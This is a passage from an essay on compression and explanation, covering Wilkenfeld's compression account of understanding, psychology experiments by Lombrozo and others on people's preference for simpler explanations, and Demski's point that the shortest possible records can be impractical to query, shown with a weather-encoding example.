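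Daniel Wilkenfeld applied compression to understanding in 2019. On his account, one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description, where what counts as useful depends on the situation. Someone who has memorised every product up to 100 × 100 can answer the same questions in that range as someone who knows how to multiply, but has to remember far more. A person who has a compressed encyclopedia but cannot decompress it doesn't understand its contents, because they cannot generate any information from it.

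This plausibly explains why general rules help us, but it makes understanding depend on what people can do with a description as well as on its length. We would also have to decide whether to count the skill of using a description as part of its length. If we don't, a person's description could be very short because most of their knowledge is in the skill, much as an estimation method can hide information that an explanation should contain.

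### What people prefer

Psychologists have tested whether people favour simpler explanations, usually defined as those with fewer causes. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease could cause both symptoms, while two other diseases could each cause a different one. When the students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

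That choice is reasonable if all the diseases are equally rare, so in a second experiment Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In a third, 108 students saw pictures of healthy and sick aliens instead of reading the numbers. The table shows the share of students who chose the single disease.

| Odds of the single disease against the other two together | Students who read numbers | Students who saw cases |
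|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

The students responded to the frequencies, but many chose the single disease even when it was ten times less likely. Students who read the frequencies as numbers behaved as if the single disease started with an advantage of about 4 to 1, or 2 bits. The preference also affected what students remembered. At odds of 1 to 2, those who chose the single disease estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while the other students estimated 8%, and the true figure was about 7%.

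The preference mostly disappeared when the students didn't have to combine the frequencies themselves. At odds of 2 to 3, 61% of students in the second experiment chose the single disease. Only 17% did when Lombrozo also told students how many aliens had both of the other diseases. This suggests that people use simplicity as a substitute for probabilities they don't know.

Having fewer causes is not the same as having a shorter description. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo asked 291 adults about old clocks that ran slow and skipped hours. One fault could cause both problems, or two other faults could each cause one. In one version, each fault was present in 80% of the clocks, and the explanations stated which faults were absent. The simple explanation, that a clock had only the first fault, has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%. The alternative, that it had only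 the other two faults, has a probability of 12.8%.

In the best code, the simple explanation takes 5 bits and the other takes 3, because a fault's absence is more surprising here than its presence. Yet participants favoured the simple explanation by an average of 1.1 points on a scale from −5 to 5. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo think people tend to ignore absent causes. Leaving those out gives the simple explanation a probability of 80% and the other 64%. The preference weakened in later studies that drew attention to the absent causes.

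People don't always prefer explanations with fewer causes. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study of 544 adults in which this preference was strong for one arrangement of causes and effects, modest for another and reversed for a third. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo cite earlier experiments, from *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, in which people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes. Surprise accounting similarly adds nothing to the total for a fact that follows from earlier ones.

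Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, suggest that people expect simple explanations to be more probable in advance and complex ones to fit the facts better. They asked one group whether an elf picked at random was more likely to have one particular disease or two others. They asked another group whether an elf with the one disease or an elf with the two was more likely to develop two particular symptoms. On a scale from −5 for the one disease to 5 for the two, the first group's answers averaged −2.2 and the second group's averaged 1.4. A two-part code also has a component for each of these judgments, but it calculates the fit instead of estimating it from the number of causes.

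These experiments measure what people find satisfying or likely, and in several of them the popular answer was the less probable one. They therefore give little support to the idea that shorter explanations are better. But they show that a score in bits would sometimes differ from people's judgement because people were mistaken.

### Records that are too compressed to use

A short, accurate description can still be of little help in answering a particular question. Demski, who explained the theory of condensation, argues that the best compression often mixes all the information together, so answering even a small question can require decompressing everything.

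Suppose sun, cloud and rain are equally common and we want to record the weather for 1,000 days. We could use two binary digits for each day. Grouping the days saves space, because five days have 243 possible combinations, which fit into eight digits instead of ten. To make the shortest record, we number all 3^1000 possible sequences and write down the number of the one that occurred.

| Record | Total bits | Bits to read for one day's weather |
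|---|---|---|
| Two digits for each day | 2,000 | 2 |
| Eight digits for every five days | 1,600 | 8 |
| One number for all 1,000 days | 1,585 | up to 1,585 |

The last record is less than 1% shorter than the one before, but to find out whether it rained on a particular day, we may have to decode the whole number. The shortest record is best if we only want to store the data, but one of the longer ones would be better for looking up particular days, and the choice depends on which questions we expect to ask.
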